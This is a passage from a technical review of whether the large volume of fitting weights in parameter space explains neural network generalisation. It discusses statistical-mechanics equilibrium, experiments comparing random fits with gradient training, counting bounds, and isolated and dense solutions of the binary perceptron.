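| 362 | 3.62 | 37 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 10⁴³⁴³ to 1 |

A macrostate can hold nearly all the volume only if it covers a range of values. Lavis (2007), in *Boltzmann, Gibbs and the Concept of Equilibrium*, shows this for spins that point either up or down. Only 0.8% of the arrangements of 10,000 spins have exactly 5,000 pointing up, and this share shrinks as the number of spins grows. But 99.999% of them have between 4,779 and 5,221 pointing up, which is within 2.2 percentage points of half. To cover the same share, the range has to extend 7 percentage points either side of half for 1,000 spins, and 22 percentage points for 100.

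Lazarovici (2018), in *On Boltzmann vs. Gibbs and the Equilibrium in Statistical Mechanics*, argues that Boltzmann used "equilibrium" to mean a range of this kind, since large-scale measurements cannot distinguish the arrangements in it. The range narrows because the average of many independent quantities is usually close to its expected value (the law of large numbers). Lazarovici stresses that independence is a very strong assumption, which interactions between particles often violate.

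In a very small system, the most common entropy may not be the highest. Of the 16 arrangements of four spins, 6 have two spins up, 4 have one up and 4 have three up. The macrostate with two spins up is the largest, with an entropy of ln 6, but a random arrangement is more likely to have an entropy of ln 4, because 8 arrangements do. Lavis had earlier found the same effect in simulations of small systems, which he described in *Boltzmann and Gibbs*.

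A system is ergodic if, in the long run and from almost any starting point, the share of time it spends in each region equals that region's share of the volume. If nearly even arrangements fill 99.999% of the volume, an ergodic gas spends 99.999% of its time in them.

### Why size alone is not enough

Without ergodicity, a system can spend much of its time outside a region that holds almost all the volume. In an example from Lavis, 10,000 spins sit on a ring, with 509 flippers at random places between them. At each step, every spin moves one place clockwise and reverses if it passes a flipper. After 10,000 steps every spin has passed all 509 flippers and so points the opposite way, and after 20,000 steps the ring is back where it started. It can therefore visit at most 20,000 of its 2^10,000 arrangements. In Lavis's run, which started with 9,993 spins up, the ring spent only 4,658 of 10,000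 steps in the range that contains 99.999% of all arrangements, although its average entropy was within 1% of the maximum.

Many systems that statistical mechanics describes well are not ergodic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) lists solids, whose molecules vibrate around fixed positions, and even the ideal gas. Some physicists conclude that the argument does not need ergodicity. They argue that if nearly all microstates are equilibrium ones, a system that starts elsewhere can hardly avoid reaching them. Critics such as Roman Frigg and Jos Uffink reply that this does not follow without some assumption about how the system moves. For example, a system whose state never changes will not reach the largest macrostate if it starts outside it.

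*Rethinking Boltzmannian Equilibrium* (Werndl and Frigg, 2015) defines equilibrium as the macrostate in which a system spends most of its time, and proves that this macrostate must be large. If the system spends at least a share α of its time in the macrostate from all but a fraction ε of starting states, then the macrostate fills at least α(1 − ε) of the state space's volume. With α = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, this is at least 94%.

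The theorem holds because the motion preserves volume. If copies of the system start out evenly spread, the share of copies inside the macrostate always equals the macrostate's share of the volume, so the average share of time the copies spend there also equals that share. Gradient descent does not preserve volume, so the theorem does not apply to it. In a bowl-shaped loss, for example, every starting point moves to the minimum and stays there, even though the minimum is a single point with no volume.

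### The equilibrium test accuracy

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied the idea to small networks that learn to tell apart the two arms of a spiral. Zhang describes the equilibrium state as roughly the state of maximum entropy, but calculates an average over all test accuracies A at a given training loss L:

⟨A(L)⟩ = ∫ A e^(S(L, A)) dA / ∫ e^(S(L, A)) dA,

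where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is the mean test accuracy of a fair draw from all the weights with that loss. The unknown constant in S multiplies both integrals by the same factor, so it cancels.

A simpler method is to take the test accuracy at the highest point of the entropy map. The two methods can disagree in small networks. Suppose only three test accuracies are possible at some loss. The entropy is highest at 90%, lower by 0.005 per weight at 80%, and lower by 0.01 per weight at 70%. The highest point is at 90% whatever the size of the network. With 116 weights, the relative volumes are 1, 0.56 and 0.31, so the average accuracy, weighted by volume, is 83.7%. With 362 weights it is 88.2%, and with 10,000 it is almost exactly 90%.

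Yang and colleagues used the average for their network with 116 weights and the highest point for their other tasks, reasoning that the volume is sharply peaked. This is reasonable if entropy gaps grow in proportion to the number of weights, but they may not. Test accuracy is not a sum of independent contributions from the weights, because every test example passes through the same weights. For instance, adding weights that have no effect on the output multiplies every macrostate's volume by the same factor. Growing a network from 116 to 10,000 weights this way would still leave odds of about 3 to 1. Researchers therefore have to check how wide the peak is on the entropy map.

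The average can also be misleading when the map has two peaks. Lazarovici's example is a simple model of a magnet, which at low temperature points either up or down, although its average magnetisation is zero. Similarly, suppose that half the volume at some loss belongs to networks that memorise and have a test accuracy of 10%, and half to networks that generalise perfectly. The formula then gives 55%, but none of these networks has that accuracy.

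### Whether training meets the premises

Nothing in training makes all weights of equal loss equally likely. Practitioners draw the starting weights from a distribution they choose, usually in a region of high loss, and gradient descent then takes each starting point to particular weights of low loss. Zhang's box matches the usual scale of weights in a trained network, but training still does not reach all weights in the box with equal probability.

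Suppose a loss depends on one weight and has two equally deep minima, at −1 and 1, with a barrier at 0. The curvature is 1 at the left minimum and 100 at the right one. At low loss the left valley is ten times as wide, so a weight drawn uniformly from all those with low loss is ten times as likely to be in the left valley. But if the starting weight is uniformly random between −2 and 2, gradient descent with small steps ends in each valley half the time. Noise of equal strength everywhere would eventually restore the 10 to 1 odds at low temperature, but SGD's noise varies in strength with the weight.

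Training lowers the loss over time, whereas the energy of an isolated gas stays constant. The equilibrium test accuracy can change with the loss, so to stay in equilibrium, a network would have to explore the weights at each loss before moving on to the next. Zhang and colleagues compare fast training to cooling a material so quickly that it gets stuck out of equilibrium.

Even at a fixed loss, free exploration could take longer than any training run. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the time noise takes to free deep linear networks from temporarily stable states grows like e^(ΔE/T), where ΔE is the effective height of the barrier and T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. For the estimated ΔE of 0.15, the exponential factor is about 20 at T = 0.05 but about 10¹³ at T = 0.005, with T in the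 same units. The lowest path over the barrier was only about 0.003 high. The paper attributes the fiftyfold difference between this height and the effective height to entropy and curvature in a space of 170 dimensions, where such a path can be hard to find.

Zecchina and Perrupato explain that the most numerous solutions of the perceptron with two-valued weights are isolated and far apart, and that samplers which follow the Boltzmann distribution get trapped in local minima. The algorithms that learn efficiently instead reach rare, dense clusters of solutions, which also generalise well. This is strong evidence against assuming that training ends in the largest region, although the theory covers an idealised network with random data.

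Test accuracy plays much the same role as the even spread of a gas. The gradient depends only on the training examples, so it doesn't directly push the weights towards higher test accuracy. Under the Boltzmann distribution, weights with equal training loss are equally probable, so among them, one test accuracy can be more common than another only because it fills a larger volume of weight space. Outside equilibrium, the starting weights and the path of training can also affect test accuracy. Practitioners influence it too when they use held-out examples to choose the learning rate or decide when to stop training.

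### Equilibrium as a reference point

Defenders of the equilibrium picture can accept most of these objections, because they do not claim that ordinary training reaches equilibrium. Zhang found that trained networks had lower test accuracy than the equilibrium average at the same training loss, and concluded that they were out of equilibrium. The equilibrium state serves here as a reference point, giving the accuracy expected of a network drawn at random from those with the same training loss, so any difference in a trained network must come from the training procedure. This comparison requires a reliable entropy map and a sensible base measure, but no assumption about how training explores weight space.

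Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *The Grokked Illusion*, extended the comparison beyond test accuracy, using a small transformer with about 215,000 weights that learns addition modulo 67. They ran a Wang–Landau sampler for 120 million epochs to obtain an equilibrium network, while ordinary training took 120 epochs. This million-fold difference overstates how long it takes to reach equilibrium at one loss, because the sampler had to cover a range of losses and accuracies.

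Both networks had a test accuracy of 100%. The researchers then trained each to memorise 500 random examples while continuing to train on the original data. Accuracy on the original test fell to about 75% for the ordinarily trained network, but only to about 95% for the equilibrium one. However, the ten repeats all started from the same two networks, and the equilibrium network had a higher training loss (about 0.37, compared with 0.14), so the difference in robustness may not be due to entropy alone.

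Some of the same researchers also use volume to explain why training works. Zhang concludes that badly overfitted weights exist but have too little entropy to be a probable result of training. Yang and colleagues call the larger volume of generalising weights a thermodynamic explanation of generalisation. These claims treat the largest region as more than a reference point, because they assume that training tends to end in larger regions. They could still be right if the differences in volume are too large for any bias in training to overcome. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) raises a similar objection to the entropy account of delayed generalisation, namely that the account shows that generalising solutions are accessible but does not directly describe how training reaches them.

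Yang and colleagues used a low-temperature simulation to check their entropy map for a small digit classifier, and it provides the best evidence that volume can move a network towards the predicted accuracy. In four runs, test accuracy slowly climbed towards the predicted 0.76, compared with 0.68 for SGD. Volume is the most likely cause of the rise, because the forces in this simulation came from the training loss alone, whereas the sampler that produced the entropy map also used forces from test accuracy. But a constant-temperature simulation is designed to make weight settings of equal loss equally likely in the long run, so it tests exploration in a small network but not whether SGD is equally likely to reach each of those settings.

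## Whether the largest regions of fitting weights generalise well

If the volume hypothesis is right, networks drawn at random from all those that fit the training data should usually generalise well. They should do worse than trained networks if good generalisation instead depends on gradient training selecting the good solutions. Researchers have therefore compared the two on new examples, where equal performance would mean that gradient training adds nothing to generalisation beyond finding a fit.

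### Two explanations of good test accuracy

Of the functions that fit the training data, far more generalise badly than well. With 100 test images in two classes, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible labellings, and a large enough network can produce any of them while fitting the training data perfectly. More than half of these labellings contain between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10²⁵ contains three or fewer. If every labelling took up the same volume of weight space, a network chosen at random from those that fit the training data would do no better than random guessing. The volume hypothesis can therefore hold only if accurate labellings take up vastly more volume, on average, than inaccurate ones.

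Many small minima with similar test performance can add up to a large volume, as Fan, Sandlund and Ko point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025). For example, a million narrow minima, each with a thousandth of the volume of one wide minimum, together have a thousand times its volume.

The hypothesis also has a weak version, that a typical fitting network generalises much better than chance, and a strong version, that it generalises as well as a trained one. Most of the dispute is about the strong version.

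The case for gradient training rests partly on proofs for simple models. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the boundary with the largest margin, the distance to the nearest training example. For deep networks, researchers usually point to a tendency towards small weights or towards flat minima. A *Paper Deep Dive* (2026) from LMU's Chair for Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence describes experiments by Maria Matveev and colleagues in which these two tendencies conflict when the learning rate is about as large as the curvature allows. Neither tendency alone explained generalisation, and networks generalised best when the two were balanced. The view that gradient training explains generalisation therefore does not yet have a single agreed mechanism either.

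### Early comparisons with random networks

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared training with random draws one function at a time. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images, each time from different random starting weights, and recorded how it then labelled 100 test images. Two networks that gave the same 100 labels counted as the same function.

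No computer could find a fit to 10,000 images by drawing weights at random, so Mingard and colleagues drew a million functions from a Gaussian process instead. This is a probability distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide, and a direct calculation can adjust it to take the training data into account.

The two samples were nearly the same. The mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random draws. Functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random draws. In each sample, a few tens of the roughly 10³⁰ possible functions made up 90% of the total.

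The agreement improved as Mingard and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images. It broke down when they gave 20% of the training images random labels. The random draws then had a mean test error of 5.8%, compared with 13.4% for SGD, and only 24.3% of the trained networks computed a function that also appeared among the random draws.

They suggest that a function with a large volume usually also has a large basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to it. This would hold only if volumes differ by so many orders of magnitude that nothing else about training can overturn their ranking. Random labels make the differences smaller, which fits the weaker agreement. The study's main weakness is that its Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Pakman and colleagues object that the result does not carry over directly to practical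 networks.

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* proposed the volume hypothesis under that name. Chiang, Ni and colleagues actually drew weights at random, using a guess-and-check method that redraws all the weights until the network fits the training examples perfectly. They used LeNet, a small image classifier, with more than 10,000 weights and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. The network could fit the training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong, yet guess-and-check reached a test accuracy comparable to that of SGD.

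In slides about the work, Chiang and colleagues explain that they compared SGD with random fits only among networks with similar training losses, calculated after normalising the weights. They write that SGD would otherwise do much better, because most random fits have a high normalised loss. So SGD could still gain an advantage by reaching low losses that random draws seldom reach.

### Initialisation and the margin

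Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the agreement to how Chiang and colleagues initialised SGD. Chiang and colleagues drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, a range that is large for such a network and makes its output scores large. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the cross-entropy is therefore close to zero and the gradient almost vanishes. Training then stalls while the boundary is still close to some of the examples.

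Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, using 16 training images. With large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy, compared with 82.8% for guess-and-check. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. The change of scale did not affect guess-and-check, because rescaling a layer does not change how these ReLU networks classify.

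They also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training raised their test accuracy in almost all cases. SGD could therefore reach fits that generalised better, although these took up too little volume for random draws to find them often.

A second problem arose in comparing networks of different widths. Chiang and colleagues had divided each network's output by the norms of its layers, but a layer's norm can grow with width even when the function gets no steeper. For example, a layer whose weights form a 100 × 100 identity matrix passes its input on unchanged, yet its norm is 10. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope they found in the output at any training or test image, which is more closely related to the margin.

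At a fixed loss, random networks became more accurate with width under the older normalisation and less accurate under the newer one. The average accuracy over all random fits, which needs no normalisation, stayed about the same as the networks grew wider, apart from a slight rise in one case. SGD improved with width and found larger margins. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD. They attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, because adding layers made the random networks worse and the trained ones no better.

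With the small training sets, SGD did not find the best weights either. Peleg and Hein's narrowest network generalised much better when they trained it on 400 images, which proves that good weights were available to it.

All these comparisons with random draws used two classes and at most 32 training images, because the number of draws needed for a perfect fit grows exponentially with the number of images.

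### The high-entropy advantage

Wang–Landau sampling avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues, who were the first to use it to study test performance, came to the opposite conclusion in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026. At each training loss, they found the test performance with the highest entropy and compared it with that of conventionally trained networks at the same loss. The highest-entropy states generally did better, which the researchers call the high-entropy advantage.

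Yang and colleagues used varied but small tasks. The simplest was a spiral pattern with 40 training points, learned by networks with at least 116 weights. A network with 6,661 weights predicted house prices, and one with 362 weights learned a reduced version of the handwritten digits from 250 images. They also used a dataset on polymers, and trained a small residual network, which has shortcuts around its layers, to tell deer from frogs. Across these tasks, the highest-entropy states matched or beat the trained networks.

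For the digit classifier, equilibrium accuracy was 0.76, compared with 0.68 for SGD, so a typical random network made a quarter fewer errors than the trained one.

This kind of result depends on how well the networks were trained, because poor training would look like a high-entropy advantage. Yang and colleagues tuned their training methods, and for the regression version of the spiral task they used Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. Careless training is therefore an unlikely explanation, but another training method might still have closed the gap.

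The advantage was larger in narrow networks and had faded at a width of 1,000, where the network has about a million weights. Peleg and Hein's experiments may explain this, because width improved SGD in their networks but not the typical random fit. If the same holds here, SGD catches up as networks get wider, while the equilibrium accuracy hardly changes. Networks used in practice are usually wide, so the fading matters more for the strong version of the volume hypothesis than the results on the smallest networks do. The advantage may also depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues later reported a larger one in networks that generalise only long after they have fitted their training data.

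### Binary networks with 30 to 600 images

Pakman and colleagues tried to explain why Yang's results conflict with Peleg and Hein's. They suspected that the size of the training set caused the difference, so they estimated the joint density of states over training and test accuracy for training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, with ten classes. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images.

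All weights in their networks are +1 or −1. The base network applies six small image filters, followed by a hidden layer of 64 units, and has 75,958 weights. A wider version has 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights. A deeper version adds a second layer of filters to the base network and has 76,282 weights. For each network, the accuracy of random sampling is the test accuracy at which the density of fitting weight settings peaks.

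For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, a method that updates hidden real-valued weights but uses only their signs to compute the output. They ran it both on the whole training set at every step (GD) and on small batches (SGD). For the base network on MNIST, the accuracy of random sampling rose from 28.5% with 30 images to 66.6% with 300 and 75.0% with 600. The accuracy of GD rose from 58.7% to 83.2% and 88.5%.

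The table gives the lead of gradient training over random sampling, in percentage points of test accuracy.

| Data and network | GD, 30 images | GD, 300 | GD, 600 | SGD, 30 images | SGD, 300 | SGD, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
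| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

Gradient training did better in every case. Its lead shrank in every comparison between 30 and 300 images, and in eight of the twelve between 300 and 600. The exceptions are the deeper network on MNIST, for both GD and SGD, and the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST, for SGD only. The SGD increases are all about one point or less, and the accuracies of individual training runs varied by several points, so these exceptions may be noise, as may the smaller decreases.

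Small-batch noise does not seem to cause the lead. GD has no such noise, yet its average accuracy was higher than SGD's in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and data.

The support that GD's shrinking lead gives the volume hypothesis depends on how the lead is measured. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling achieved 38% of GD's improvement over guessing (10% accuracy) with 30 images and 83% with 600. By this measure, volume accounts for a growing share of the success. But a lead in percentage points tends to shrink anyway as both accuracies approach 100%. The random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the GD network with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, but it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The claim that GD's advantage shrinks with more data is therefore secure for Fashion-MNIST but open to question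 for MNIST.

Pakman and colleagues also found that the density curves narrowed around their peaks as the training set grew. When the training set is small, the networks that fit it vary widely in test accuracy, and gradient training reaches unusually good ones. This variation shrinks with more data, so an unusually good network has less of an advantage.

### Why the studies disagree

The three experiments differ in more than the amount of data.

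| | Peleg and Hein | Yang and colleagues | Pakman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Real-valued | Real-valued, in a box | +1 or −1 |
| Random networks share | Zero training errors | The same training loss | Zero training errors |
| Training examples | Up to 32 | 40 (spiral), 250 (digits) | 30, 300, 600 |
| Gradient method | SGD with a fixed learning rate | Tuned SGD or Adam | BinaryConnect with Adam at one learning rate |
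| Better on test data | SGD | Highest-entropy states, or about equal | GD and SGD |

Pakman and colleagues place Yang's experiments in a high-sample regime and Peleg and Hein's in a low-sample one, but the absolute sample sizes don't support this division. Yang and colleagues used 40 data points in the spiral task and 250 images in the digit task, fewer than the 300 images at which Pakman and colleagues still found gradient training ahead by 6 to 17 points.

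The explanation works better if one counts weights per training example. Yang's digit classifier has 1.4 weights per image and the smallest spiral network has 2.9 per point, while Pakman's networks have between 127 and about 5,000. The high-entropy advantage also faded when Yang and colleagues made the network much wider, which raises this ratio. Mingard's study is a counterexample, though not a decisive one. Its network had about 185 weights per image, yet random draws did as well as SGD. But the task was easier, with only two classes, and the Gaussian process may have overstated how well the random draws did.

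Another possible cause is that the random networks match the trained ones in having zero errors, but not in having a low loss. Suppose the score of the right class exceeds that of the wrong one by a margin m. The example counts as correct if m is above zero, but its cross-entropy, ln(1 + e^(−m)), falls to 0.01 only when m reaches about 4.6. When the weights are confined to a box, they cannot keep growing to increase m, so a network with a low loss must have its weights arranged to give large margins. Most random networks with zero errors have only small margins.

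An equal-loss comparison therefore covers only a small part of the fitting volume, where networks classify the training data with the largest margins. Peleg and Hein found that SGD's higher test accuracy went together with larger margins. If larger margins generally explain gradient training's advantage, Yang and colleagues removed much of that advantage by comparing networks at the same loss. Both results could then be correct, because SGD could beat a typical fit without beating a typical setting of the weights with the same low loss.

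Binary weights may also put random sampling at a disadvantage. With real-valued weights, a network can make an unneeded unit harmless by giving it a small outgoing weight. A weight of ±1 always passes the unit's output on, so other units have to cancel it. BinaryConnect has the same restriction, but gradient training can adjust many weights together to cancel the output.

Better training settings could only have reduced the high-entropy advantage that Yang and colleagues found. Gradient training won in Pakman's study of binary networks, and better settings could only have increased its lead, so poor tuning cannot explain that result.

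The two studies differ in too many ways for the trend in Pakman's study to explain Yang's result by itself. The trend would have to continue well past 600 images for random sampling to match gradient training, which was still 5 to 14 points ahead at that size. Running both kinds of comparison, at zero errors and at equal loss, on the same real-valued networks would separate the effect of the training loss from that of the data.

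### Volume as a consequence of simplicity

Why some functions have large volumes may itself need an explanation. Mingard and colleagues found that the probabilities of functions that fit the training data can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and that the probable ones tend to be simple. They measured complexity by the fraction of images close enough to a decision boundary that a small change to the image changes the answer. Functions with few such images had larger volumes and fewer test errors.

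This preference is called simplicity bias, and random networks have it before training. It arises because many weight settings compute the same function, and a simple function leaves more of the weights free to vary.

Pakman and colleagues argue that the volume hypothesis is a consequence of simplicity bias rather than a competing explanation. In their view, saying that fitting networks generalise because generalising networks fill most of the volume almost restates the observation. Simplicity bias depends only on the network and the distribution of its weights, while generalisation also depends on the test data, as in the eight-state perceptron.

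They are right about the order of explanation. The way a network turns weights into functions determines which functions have a large volume, and the volume then determines how likely a random draw is to produce each one. But simplicity bias does not explain generalisation alone either, because it helps only if the rule behind the data is also simple. In Mingard's experiment with random labels, which follow no simple rule, the preference for accurate functions was much weaker.

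Simplicity is no easier to measure. The standard definition, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. No algorithm can calculate it in general, so researchers rely on substitutes. Functions that take up more volume are also not always simpler. In the one-weight model by Lau and colleagues, described earlier, a random lookup table takes up far more volume than the identity function. Volume is still useful because experiments can estimate it, and simplicity bias is still a reason to expect volume to favour good solutions on many real tasks.

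More direct evidence that the bias towards simple functions matters comes from weakening it. As Pakman and colleagues recount, Mingard and others showed in 2025 that networks generalise worse when put into a "chaotic" regime, which weakens this bias.

### Theory of typical fitting networks

A short calculation shows why weights drawn at random from those that fit the training data generalise when the right function occupies a large volume of weight space. Suppose the network can compute the function that gives the correct labels, and a random draw of weights computes it with probability p. Call a network bad if it mislabels more than a fraction ε of new examples.

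A bad network gets N independent training examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). Averaged over possible training sets, bad fits therefore fill at most e^(−εN) of the total volume. The correct function always fits, so all fits together fill at least p. It follows that

probability that a random fit is bad ≤ e^(−εN) / p.

N ≥ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ))/ε training examples are enough to bring this below δ. Here ln(1/p) is the entropy of the whole weight space minus the entropy of the weights that compute the correct function. The total number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a huge network can generalise from few examples if the correct function takes up a large enough fraction of weight space.

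Yakir Berchenko, one of Pakman's co-authors, used an argument of this type, as did Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024). Buzaglo and colleagues show that if the labels come from a narrow network, the teacher, typical fits of a larger network generalise.

For example, let every weight be −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability. The teacher has 100 inputs, 10 hidden units and one output, which gives it 1,010 weights. The larger network has 100 hidden units and 10,100 weights. It computes the teacher's function if ten of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the other 90 have an outgoing weight of zero, whatever their incoming weights are. This fixes only 1,100 weights, so p is at least 3^(−1,100), and ln(1/p) is at most about 1,208. About 12,100 examples are then enough for a random fit to have an error rate of at most 10% with a probability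 of 99%. Guaranteeing this for every possible fit, by counting all 3^(10,100) settings, would require about 111,000 examples.

The same kind of count can be applied to Pakman's base network, which has 2^(75,958) settings. The counting argument requires about 211,000 training images to guarantee with 99% probability that all fits have a test accuracy of at least 75%. Random sampling reached 75.0% with 600 images. Such guarantees are usually pessimistic, but a difference this large is good evidence for the weak version of the volume hypothesis, even though GD did better than random sampling.

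The formula does not show whether gradient training does better than a random fit. It also assumes that the labels have no errors and that the network can compute the correct function exactly, and the value of p is unknown for real images.

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, compared the two methods for matrix factorisation, in which a model learns a matrix as a product of several adjustable matrices. They proved that guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices get wider, so gradient descent is provably better in this setting. They also proved that guess-and-check improves as the number of matrices grows. The experiments on image classifiers do not follow this pattern.

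| Study | Random fits in wider networks | Random fits in deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues (matrix factorisation) | Worse | Better |
| Peleg and Hein (two classes) | About the same | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues (ten classes, binary weights) | Better in five of six cases | Better in three cases, worse in three |

In the teacher example, each extra hidden unit adds 1.1 to the bound on ln(1/p), so the guarantee weakens slowly with width. This is in the same direction as the theorem of Alexander and colleagues, but a weaker guarantee need not mean lower accuracy. The comparison of depths by Pakman and colleagues is also a mild test, because the deeper network has only 324 more weights than the base network. They attribute the differences between their results and those of Peleg and Hein to the particular networks and datasets. Alexander and colleagues conclude that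 even in simple settings there may be no simple answer to whether networks need gradient descent to generalise.

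## Counting the solutions around a given solution

If weights are drawn at random from all those that fit the training data, the chance of getting each kind of solution depends only on its total volume. Training also depends on how that volume is arranged, because an algorithm that moves in small steps finds a broad region more easily than scattered points. In the perceptron with weights of ±1, these two factors favour different solutions. As noted earlier, almost all of its solutions (the settings that classify every training pattern correctly) are isolated, but efficient algorithms reach rare dense clusters.

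### Isolated solutions

Krauth and Mézard calculated a capacity of about 0.83 patterns per weight for random patterns with random labels. Jian Ding and Nike Sun have since proved that solutions exist below this value, and Brice Huang has proved that none exist above it. Both proofs relied on numerical conditions that later work verified.

The labels can also come from a teacher, a second perceptron with its own weights of ±1. The teacher's weights are then always a solution, and according to Zecchina and Perrupato, they are the only one above about 1.25 patterns per weight.

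With a teacher, a short calculation shows how isolated a typical solution is. Given the patterns and their labels, the teacher is equally likely to be any of the settings that fit, so its surroundings are those of a typical solution. Flipping k of the N weights turns the weight vector by an angle θ, where cos θ = 1 − 2k/N. The new setting agrees with the teacher on a random pattern with probability 1 − θ/π. With P patterns, the expected number of solutions k flips away is therefore

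C(N, k) (1 − θ/π)^P,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k weights out of N. The table gives this number for a perceptron with 1,000,000 weights and 500,000 patterns.

| Weights flipped | Expected number of other solutions at that distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹³² |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹⁸⁵ |
| 10,000 | 10^10,010 |

The expected number of other solutions stays below 1 up to about 2,000 flips. A typical solution therefore has none nearby, even though the expected number further out is enormous.

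This calculation does not carry over to random labels, because there is no teacher to start from. For random labels, Gong and Li (2026) proved in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* that solutions are typically isolated. For any fixed number of patterns per weight, almost every solution has no other solution within δN flips, where δ is a small positive constant. At most a fraction e^(−c√N) of solutions are exceptions, where c is another constant. Gong and Li explain that even one flip usually ruins a solution because it changes the sum for every pattern, and about √N of the patterns have sums so close to zero that one flip can change the answer.

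Some efficient algorithms provably succeed, even though a search gets no sign that it is close to a solution when no other solutions are nearby. An online algorithm looks at one input at a time, across all the patterns, and permanently fixes that input's weight. *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* (2026) determines how many patterns per weight such algorithms can handle. Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, give the limit as between 0.327 and 0.367.

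Li and Schoenbach also proved that an online algorithm almost never outputs an isolated solution in a large perceptron. Once the algorithm has fixed all but the last few weights, any two solutions that share the fixed weights differ in only a few places, so neither is isolated. At most one isolated solution can therefore remain, and to reach it the algorithm must set every remaining weight correctly before seeing later inputs, which they showed rarely happens.

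*Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) covers algorithms whose output changes little when the patterns change slightly. Gong and Li combine its result with their own theorem and conclude that any stable algorithm that reliably solves the perceptron finds atypical solutions.

### Local entropy

Physicists describe these atypical solutions by counting the other solutions near each one. Let n(W, d) be the number of solutions that differ from a solution W in a fraction d of the N weights. The local entropy of W at distance d is (1/N) ln n(W, d).

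The Franz–Parisi construction, from the theory of spin glasses, draws the reference solution W fairly from all solutions and averages its local entropy over draws and datasets. In the binary perceptron a fair draw gives an isolated reference, so this method finds no solutions nearby. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015) introduced a method that favours crowded references instead. Zecchina and Perrupato write its free energy as

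F(d, y) = −(1/(N y)) ⟨ln Σ n(W, d)^y⟩,

where the sum runs over all solutions W and the brackets denote an average over datasets. Each reference gets a weight of n(W, d)^y. At y = 0 all solutions would count equally, and a larger y gives more weight to solutions with many neighbours.

For example, suppose a million solutions have 2 neighbours each at some distance, and 10 solutions have 1,000 neighbours each. The 10 crowded solutions together have 0.001% of the total weight at y = 0, 0.5% at y = 1, 71% at y = 2 and 99.9% at y = 3.

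So y acts like an inverse temperature, except that it favours crowded references instead of low energies. Two entropies follow from F. The internal entropy, −∂(yF)/∂y, is the average local entropy of the favoured references. The external entropy is the logarithm of the number of such references, divided by the number of weights. Raising y selects more crowded and rarer references until the external entropy reaches zero. A negative value would mean fewer than one reference, so the calculation stops at zero, and the result there is taken to describe the most crowded solutions.

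The local entropy of these solutions is positive at short distances when there are fewer than 0.83 patterns per weight for random labels, or 1.25 for teacher labels. It also rises steadily with distance until the number of patterns per weight reaches about 0.77 for random labels, or about 1.1 for teacher labels, when the calculation becomes inconsistent. Zecchina and Perrupato report the conjecture that at these last two thresholds the densest clusters break into separate pieces and learning becomes hard even for the best algorithms, although solutions still exist.

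*Subdominant Dense Clusters* also found that solutions in the dense regions generalise better than typical ones, probably because of their margins. Zecchina and Perrupato describe the clusters as nested around large-margin solutions, which still give the right answer when an input changes slightly, and so should also be right on a new example that resembles a training example. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) found the same combination of isolated typical solutions and accessible dense regions when weights can take more than two values.

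Mathematicians have proved some parts of this account, while others rest on the replica method or on conjecture.

| Claim about the binary perceptron | Status |
|---|---|
| With random labels, solutions exist up to about 0.83 patterns per weight | Replica prediction, now proved |
| With random labels, almost all solutions are isolated | Replica prediction, now proved |
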